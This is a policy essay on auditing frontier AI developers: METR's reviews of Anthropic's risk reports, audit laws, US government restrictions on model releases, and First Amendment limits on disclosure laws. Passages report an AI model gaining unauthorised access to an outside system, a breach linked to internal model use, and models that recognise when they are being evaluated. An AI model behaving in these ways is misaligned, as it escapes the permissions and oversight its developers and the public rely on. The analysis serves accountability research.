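Companies are reluctant to let outsiders examine their models closely because this could expose trade secrets or private data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much difference close access makes. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their access to the audited model, the number of queries, and their size, which stood in for computing power. With the least access, the auditing network received only the model's answers. With more, it also received the model's raw scores or word probabilities, and then the activations of the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate results of its calculations.

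| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing power |
| Detect a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to hidden layers |
| Detect lies in a chatbot's replies | Four large language models | Access to one hidden layer; further layers added little |

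An auditor can sometimes make up for poor access with more queries or more computing power, so the two sides can negotiate over these terms. But this substitution works badly when the auditor suspects the company of tampering with the evidence, and a company that is tampering has the most reason to refuse access.

Two of the three experiments used models far simpler than a frontier model. Goyal and colleagues also knew the right answers in advance and used them to train the auditing networks, but a real auditor may not know which of a model's replies are lies. The experiments did not cover documents or logs, the main evidence an auditor needs for checking compliance. For comparison, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved.

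### METR reviews Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic voluntarily published its 186-page second Risk Report. One section assessed misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning the risk that a model with unintended aims does serious damage when it has the chance. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its first report.

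In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also claimed that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several of the remaining kinds of misalignment. If all of this is right, the company has several independent reasons to expect safety, so one of them can fail without disaster.

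Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

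METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. But Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their main reason for agreeing will also weaken as Anthropic makes its models more capable.

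The internal report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the published version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, with no way of knowing it.

In this review, METR could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence in the report. It could not establish whether that evidence was accurate or complete, because it did not inspect Anthropic's logs, interview its staff or run its own tests.

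### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR had much closer access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The question matters for safety because models that help build their successors could become dangerous faster than a company can improve its protections. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

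With that access, METR could check Anthropic's claim in its published Risk Report that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out most of this uncertainty. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

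METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

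Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewers start reading. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company discovered in August, while assembling records for METR, that this search had missed some records. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

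The public, however, saw little of the evidence on research speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose which findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important parts of its conclusions.

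Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face breach, thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, and scientists could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

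Cotra's standard is hardest to meet where an auditor has the deepest access, because companies have the most to hide from competitors there. Anthropic has since offered somewhat better terms. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, describes an arrangement, announced in October, that gives six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the assessment of research speed, Anthropic could redact anything not already public.

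### What tests cannot rule out

Some claims would remain hard to verify even if a company answered every question. If a model writes a working cyberattack in a test, the auditor knows it has that ability. But a model that shows no sign of a hidden aim may have none or may be hiding one, and the test results look the same either way. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) base their argument on this asymmetry in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They think behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias, but cannot show that a model is free of deception or hidden objectives.

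One study of 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks compared the access needed to produce the evidence each one relies on with the access independent evaluators usually get. It rated SB 53 red, the worst of three ratings, meaning the gap was too wide to close with the tools evaluators now use at scale.

That rating is somewhat harsh on SB 53, which requires companies to describe their assessments of catastrophic risk, not to prove that a model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can satisfy a law even if no one can verify its underlying claim. They also base their measure of usual access on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, before METR worked inside Anthropic. But more access would not remove the basic problem if the auditor used it only to run more behavioural tests.

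The problem is worse if models can tell when someone is testing them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, describes the institute's test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's August report had already listed as a limitation that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

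A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, and it may behave the same way regardless, but an auditor can no longer assume so. If she ran 1,000 scenarios and the 96% rate held, only 40 would show how the model acts when it apparently isn't considering whether it is being tested. If it misbehaved in 5% of such cases, there would still be a 13% chance that none of the 40 showed any misbehavior. If it misbehaved in 1% of them, that chance would be 67%.

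Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to examine models' internal activations as well as their answers. One study they cite used simple classifiers on those activations and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies, while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare. If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, then among 100,000 replies the classifiers would catch about 97 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones. They might also miss unfamiliar kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues found that greater access did not always help their auditing networks detect lies they had not been trained on. Seth and Sankarapu think these methods are not yet mature enough to meet this need.

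Compliance is easier to check in this respect because auditors don't need to know the model's internal reasoning. They can use a company's records to determine whether it ran a promised test for two weeks or two days.

### Which laws require an audit?

Illinois is the only state that will require audits of frontier developers' safety practices, starting in 2028. The auditors will not have to judge whether a developer's framework is good enough.

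Governor Newsom signed two AI audit laws in California on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, the state's term for approved outside auditors. AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Both acts define such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

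Frontier developers can use these auditors but don't have to. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as a voluntary framework. BSA, a software trade association that opposed the bill, noted in a letter that amendments on 24 August had made its voluntary status explicit. A company does not need an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. But because SB 53 is a state law, a voluntary audit of compliance with it would probably count as a covered audit. From 2029, only a registered auditor could do one.

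The August amendments also removed a proposed standards commission and the provisions requiring the state to develop minimum and advanced safety standards. According to an earlier California State Assembly analysis, the bill had counted an assessment against an advanced safety standard as a type of audit, so an auditor could have measured a company against a standard the company had not written. Under the final act, working groups will help identify safety standards, but the definition of an audit covers only compliance with state law.

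California does require companion chatbot operators to get independent child-safety audits under SB 1119, signed a day after the two audit laws. Injured children or their parents can sue over violations, according to WilmerHale. Connecticut and Virginia have audit frameworks like California's.

BSA thought it was too early for California to create an audit system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. By June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had proposed the Great American AI Act. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the discussion draft was imperfect but "very close" to his own plan for auditing frontier companies.

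### Ball's plan for certified private auditors

Ball wants private organisations to audit the leading AI companies. A federal agency or a council of appointed officials would approve the auditors. One auditor might specialise in cyber risks, another in biology, and another in how companies control AI systems that help to build better ones.

He prefers private auditors for practical reasons. Specialists in frontier AI can earn far more than the government pays, and auditors may need large amounts of computing power at short notice. They will also have to invent new methods, such as continuous audits carried out partly by AI. He also thinks foreign governments might trust a private body more than an American agency whose priorities change with each administration. That could spare companies from repeating the audits in Europe.

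The plan regulates companies rather than individual models. Developers produce many models, and better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so a rule tied to a computing threshold soon goes out of date. An audit of the whole company could also cover models it uses only internally, which the public now learns very little about.

Ball accepts that, at first, the auditors would mostly check companies against their own frameworks. He discloses that he has a stake in the idea through his affiliation with Fathom, which promotes it. He reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all said they support the broad concept. Their support makes it easier to enact, but they might also prefer it because they expect private auditors to be gentler than a regulator.

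### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

Outside auditors may not be independent of the companies they check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. He also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

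He wrote this in September, before METR published its most critical findings. METR has since called a company's report far from adequate and told readers that the company redacted most of the best evidence, so it does not look captured. But his point about authority still stands. Anthropic invited METR in and could end the arrangement, and California law would not require Anthropic to find a replacement.

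Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its assessment of research speed, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. Declining payment removes one incentive to be lenient, but METR still needs Anthropic's cooperation to do this kind of work.

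Ball's auditors would need a lot of money to compete with AI companies for staff, and the most likely source is the companies they audit. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but the company still hires its auditor and can hire a different one the next year. If one approved auditor fails three companies in ten and another passes everyone, companies will be tempted to choose the second. Ball counts competition among auditors as an advantage, but it also makes it easier for companies to find a lenient one.

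A government could assign auditors to companies and pay the auditors from a levy on the industry, much as New York will fund its new AI office by charging large developers. Auditors would then not need to please the company to be rehired, but they would have more reason to please the officials who assign the work, which is dangerous if those officials want something other than safety.

### When does a certificate become a licence?

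A compulsory audit isn't a licence if a company can fail it and keep operating. In Illinois, a company with a bad audit may face a lawsuit, but it can still release models.

Ball leaves open whether his certificate should be compulsory. In the voluntary version, certified companies would get some protection from liability, or the government would buy models only from them. A company could still release a model without a certificate, but Ball expects customers and insurers to make that expensive, so a certificate could become nearly essential for companies that sell mainly to other businesses, even if no law required one.

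In the stricter version, the largest developers would need a certificate to operate, which is licensing even if a private organisation makes the decision. It would differ from approving each model because one certificate could cover every release in a year, and a company could apply to another auditor if one refused it.

Much would also depend on whether a company's certificate stays valid during a new audit. If it expires before the audit is finished, a slow auditor can halt the company without finding anything wrong. If it stays valid until the auditor proves a violation, the company keeps the benefit of the doubt, as it would have under SB 1047. In either case, the government would have influence through its power to approve auditors, because threatening to withdraw an auditor's approval would put pressure on every company that auditor had certified.

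## What happened when the US government began to approve releases?

In June 2026 the federal government gained power over releases without certifying any auditors or passing a licensing law. By early July, two leading developers had withheld their newest models from most or all customers while officials examined them.

The government worried mainly about hacking. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Hospitals and banks could use such a model to repair their systems, but the Brennan Center notes that attackers could use it to freeze payment networks or take internet services offline.

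### A voluntary review, on paper

Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them, according to Tech Policy Press. The administration argued for weeks over how strict to be. It postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness, and cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

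President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing those models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and officials would choose those partners together. The order doesn't limit how long a model can stay restricted to trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

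The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance". Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without a supporting statute, and the order names none. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

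But the disclaimer covers only that section of the order. A later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

### Anthropic loses two models for 19 days

In a letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 pm on 12 June, the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, told the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, its newest public model, and Mythos 5, a restricted counterpart. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit over government records, says that the company had ninety minutes to comply and that the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

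Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore shut both models off for everyone, including American customers to whom the order did not apply.

The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

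One anonymous official told Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as "a last resort". Another told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks (Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*).

Anthropic could fix a weak safeguard, but it could do little about vulnerable government computers. If those computers were the real reason for the shutdown, Anthropic could not have got the model back by making it safer. The government published no evidence about the safeguard or the computers, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the danger was.

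The government's relationship with Anthropic makes its motive harder to judge. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting that in court. But Anthropic had also voluntarily shared Fable with the government and worked with it for weeks before the launch to test the model's safeguards. This cooperation did not prevent the company from losing the model.

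In late June the Commerce Department let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling the company that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models. Anthropic had therefore needed an actual licence for 18 days, though only to give foreigners access.

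The US lifted the controls under terms in which Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

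### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to customers the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick wanted all the relevant parts of government to test and approve it.

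OpenAI agreed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. The company sent officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). About 20 companies had access when the preview began on 26 June, the day OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone.

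In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making this process the "long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and from people who defend computer systems. It said it had accepted the limits because they were the fastest route to a broad release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

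| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | After release | Before release |
| How | Export-control directive | Request |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody at first; selected US organisations could use Mythos 5 from late June | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Time until general access | 19 days (Fable 5) | 13 days |
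| Conditions made public | Three commitments, reported from a letter | None |

The government treated OpenAI more leniently over a model that officials considered similar in capability. OpenAI had agreed to the government's request, and its model had no public users to cut off, which may fully explain the difference. But without published criteria, nobody outside the government can rule out favouritism.

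### A framework that only some companies have seen

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline but chose not to publish it, although the order required secrecy only for the hacking tests. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, an official conceded that the framework was unclassified but told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

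On 4 August, officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Sources briefed on the meetings described the framework to Axios that day (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but reportedly does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of government would conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

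Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt. The exemption is odd if the purpose is to catch dangers before release, because a developer can switch off a closed model but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open one. The administration may have been thinking of competition from China, whose developers release strong open models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the administration had told companies it was considering including open-weight models.

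Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to volunteer. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies outside the briefings may not opt in because they know too little about the review. Established companies know roughly what officials want, but a smaller developer cannot prepare for tests it has never seen.

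In June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Gizmodo. Those reports had been one of the public's few sources of independent test results.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text of the framework, the names of its participants, its legal basis, and its criteria for choosing trusted partners. The request did not cover the classified tests. Protect Democracy sued four agencies on 1 September. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

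The government then refused to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the nonprofit (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The White House cyber office withheld 30 records in full, totaling 60 pages, and cited national security among its reasons (Reed, 2026, *White House withholds AI testing framework records*). In early November, the public still could not read the framework.

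### How a request became hard to refuse

No statute required OpenAI to get permission to release GPT-5.6. The pressure to ask came from a power that Congress had created for a different purpose.

The Commerce Department can require a licence for exports, with immediate effect. A company that sells physical goods could keep serving its domestic customers, but an AI developer with users all over the world and no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans has to shut its service down. The department can therefore take a model off the American market even though it has no legal power to regulate that market.

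After 12 June, every other developer knew this. Officials did not have to threaten OpenAI, which could see what had happened to its main rival, Anthropic, two weeks earlier. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the treatment of Anthropic an "implicit threat" to all later models.

Uncertainty about how long a shutdown would last mattered as much as the government's power to order one. If OpenAI had cared only about days of lost sales and had known that a shutdown would last 19 days, waiting 13 days would have been the better choice only if the chance of a shutdown after refusing was above 68%. But on 26 June Fable was still offline and nobody knew when it would return. A shutdown after launch would also have stranded customers who had started to rely on OpenAI's model, so even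 a small chance of one could justify a short wait.

OpenAI did not act only out of fear. Axios's source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI also had its own reasons to be careful with a model that was good at hacking. Outsiders cannot know how long it would have waited without the example of Anthropic.

### Is it licensing?

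On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for the broad release. A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The official pointed to the disclaimer in the June order and said that all testing and meetings were voluntary.

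Lutnick had described the earlier case differently. When the controls on Anthropic ended, he wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", CyberScoop reported. Both statements can be true if Fable needed approval only because of the export order and GPT-5.6 never needed it. But according to Axios's source, Lutnick had also wanted GPT-5.6 tested and approved.

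Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order. In Hyperdimensional, he called the system "de facto involuntary licensing" and complained that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence. He thought even the administration did not know what safeguards would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos.

Timothy B. Lee reached a similar conclusion from the second case. After 12 June it was unclear whether the government had singled out Anthropic or was setting a policy for the whole industry, and he thought the request to OpenAI showed that it was setting a policy (Lee (2026), *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab spoke of "backdoor licensing". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warned that the secret framework could become as prescriptive as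 a licence. Conner was still using the label in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and asking which models the framework covered.

These critics disagree about whether the government should have such a power. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a limited power to restrict models. Transformer, an AI policy publication, says a licensing system may be necessary but calls this one "the worst version" because it was arbitrary and came after the release. On the day it lost both models, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to any restriction on releases because he thought it would put America's lead at risk (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

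The White House is right about the law, because OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 on 26 June without breaking any publicly known rule. But the critics are right about what happened in practice, at least in June and July, when both companies waited for officials before giving the public access. There is less evidence for later months because the government has not disclosed which models it reviewed, whether it objected to any, or whether any company declined to take part.

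### What the case can and cannot show about licensing

The events of 2026 show that a country can end up with something close to licensing without passing a licensing law. California's SB 53 had been in force for five months when Fable became unavailable. The law did not prevent this or require officials to explain their actions, because it imposes duties on developers, not on the federal government. When the GPT-5.6 preview began, anyone could read OpenAI's safety report on the model, but the results of the government's tests stayed private.

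The case is poor evidence about what a licence created by Congress would be like, because the system lacked most of what a statute could provide:

- **Criteria.** Anthropic could not know before the launch which flaw would cost it the model. A statute could separate a bug that the company should fix from an emergency that justifies a shutdown.
- **A deadline.** The export order had no end date. The 30 days in the June order limit how long the government has access before trusted partners do, and do not oblige it to reach a decision.
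- **An appeal.** Anthropic negotiated in private for more than two weeks. It had no public procedure for putting its evidence about the Amazon findings to anyone independent of the officials who had issued the order.
- **A legal mandate.** Congress wrote no rules on who may review models or what they may demand in return. The Atlantic Council would give the testing to CAISI and require a written finding before any shutdown.

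Arbitrary decisions in the summer of 2026 therefore do not prove that all licensing is arbitrary. Licensing could also take much longer than the 13- and 19-day delays that summer. Officials were handling two companies at a time and did not have to write down their reasons, whereas a licensing agency might have to hear objections and defend its decisions.

No one can tell whether the reviews made the public safer. The controls on Fable may have given defenders time to repair their systems, or may have denied them a useful tool. Researchers can't settle this without knowing what the testers found and what the companies changed as a result, and most of that is secret.

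The Hugging Face breach suggests a limit to any approval that covers only release. While officials were examining GPT-5.6 Sol for release, OpenAI was also using it, without the filters applied for customers, in the internal test that led to the breach. Even a thorough review of the product could have missed what the model was doing inside the company.

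## Which is easier to defend in court, disclosure or a licence?

A company can ask a court to strike down a disclosure or licensing law. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, including the freedom to stay silent, so it limits what a state can make companies publish. It may also limit licensing, if releasing a model counts as speech. Federal law can also displace state laws, which is called preemption.

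### When can a state make a company speak?

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that judges apply to laws that compel speech. Strict scrutiny, the default when a law dictates what somebody must say, is the hardest to pass. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass.

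Judges are less demanding of laws that regulate commercial speech, roughly speech connected with selling something. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state needs only a substantial interest, but the law must directly advance that interest and go no further than necessary.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. A state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement reasonably serves a substantial government interest and is not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most laws they review under this test.

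Fewer disclosure laws now qualify for lenient review under *Zauderer*. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is a controversial topic. Judges have since disagreed about whether a scientific dispute also makes a disclosure controversial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's warning about mobile phone radiation in 2019, but courts later rejected cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientists also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so required disclosures about that risk could face the same objection.

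The Ninth Circuit set another limit in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), when it blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated content such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested that a state could make a company publish its existing policies. But this law also made companies take positions on politically contentious subjects, so the court applied strict scrutiny. It also applied strict scrutiny to a law that made online businesses assess the risk of children seeing harmful content. A disclosure law is therefore easier to defend if it makes a company describe what it does rather than give an opinion.

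### A climate case with consequences for AI

The closest precedent for AI risk reports is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 9 November 2026. It concerned two California laws that require large companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions and their financial risks from climate change.

The court let California require reports on emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, since these are facts about the business that matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the court credited studies in which such reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. But the judges found the state probably could not require a company to report its suppliers' and customers' emissions.

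The court also found the whole law on climate-risk reports probably unconstitutional. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that companies had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their plans. It considered these subjective judgements on a politically contested subject.

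The ruling is preliminary and the panel was divided, so a larger panel or the Supreme Court may yet change it.

### A framework, an incident report and a risk assessment

No court has applied these precedents to SB 53. They suggest that some of its duties would be easier to defend than others.

A safety framework mostly describes the company's own practices, so it resembles the existing policies that the court in *X Corp.* said a state could make a company publish. SB 53 doesn't prescribe the company's answers or require it to endorse California's view of AI. But the company must also explain how it decides which capabilities could be catastrophic, and it must write a framework even if it has none. A challenger could compare these requirements with the climate law's questions about business planning. I think the duty to publish a framework would probably survive, though these two requirements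 are at some risk. The duty to follow the framework is easier to defend because it mainly regulates conduct.

An incident report to an agency has the strongest legal support. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on their prices. *What you don't know can hurt you*, from Part of the Appeal, interprets the decision to mean that a report to the government faces strict scrutiny only if it requires a political or ideological statement. The date and a short description of a security breach are not political or ideological. SB 53 also keeps the report confidential, whereas Oregon publishes the drug companies' reports.

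*Stolfi* is an imperfect precedent for AI because it concerned medicines already on sale, while an AI incident may involve a model that the company never sells. The drug industry has also asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. PhRMA (2026) objects in its petition to the requirement that companies write narrative justifications for their prices.

A public risk assessment is the most exposed to legal challenge. Suppose a developer's transparency report states that a model answered 12 of 200 dangerous virology questions correctly. That is a fact about a product that customers might want to know. If the report adds that the model poses a low risk of mass death, the company is making an uncertain prediction, much as it would under the climate-risk law. California could reply that SB 53 requires a summary of assessments the company has actually made of a particular model, and that catastrophe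 is a less political subject than climate policy. The second reply is weaker than it was a few years ago because politicians now argue over how seriously to take such risks.

A legislature could reduce the danger by requiring companies to publish their test methods and results, but not an overall verdict. It could also move the verdict into a confidential filing, where *Stolfi* would make it easier to defend. But the public would then lose the easiest part of the report to understand.

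### xAI's suit over training data

The first major test of an AI disclosure law concerns AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California three days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

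On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI models on the market. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, since the Supreme Court has used that test only for misleading advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he warned xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case develops.

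xAI's trade-secret claim failed at this stage because the company had not identified its secrets precisely enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The same claim would be harder to make against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision on 18 November. The court had not published a ruling by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports, so AB 2013 remains in force.

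A narrow ruling for xAI might affect only training data, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad one could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who helped file a brief against xAI, thinks the courts will probably side with California. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, although judges there might follow it.

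No one appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 in court. But Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* reports that xAI brought a second case in April, against Colorado's AI Act.

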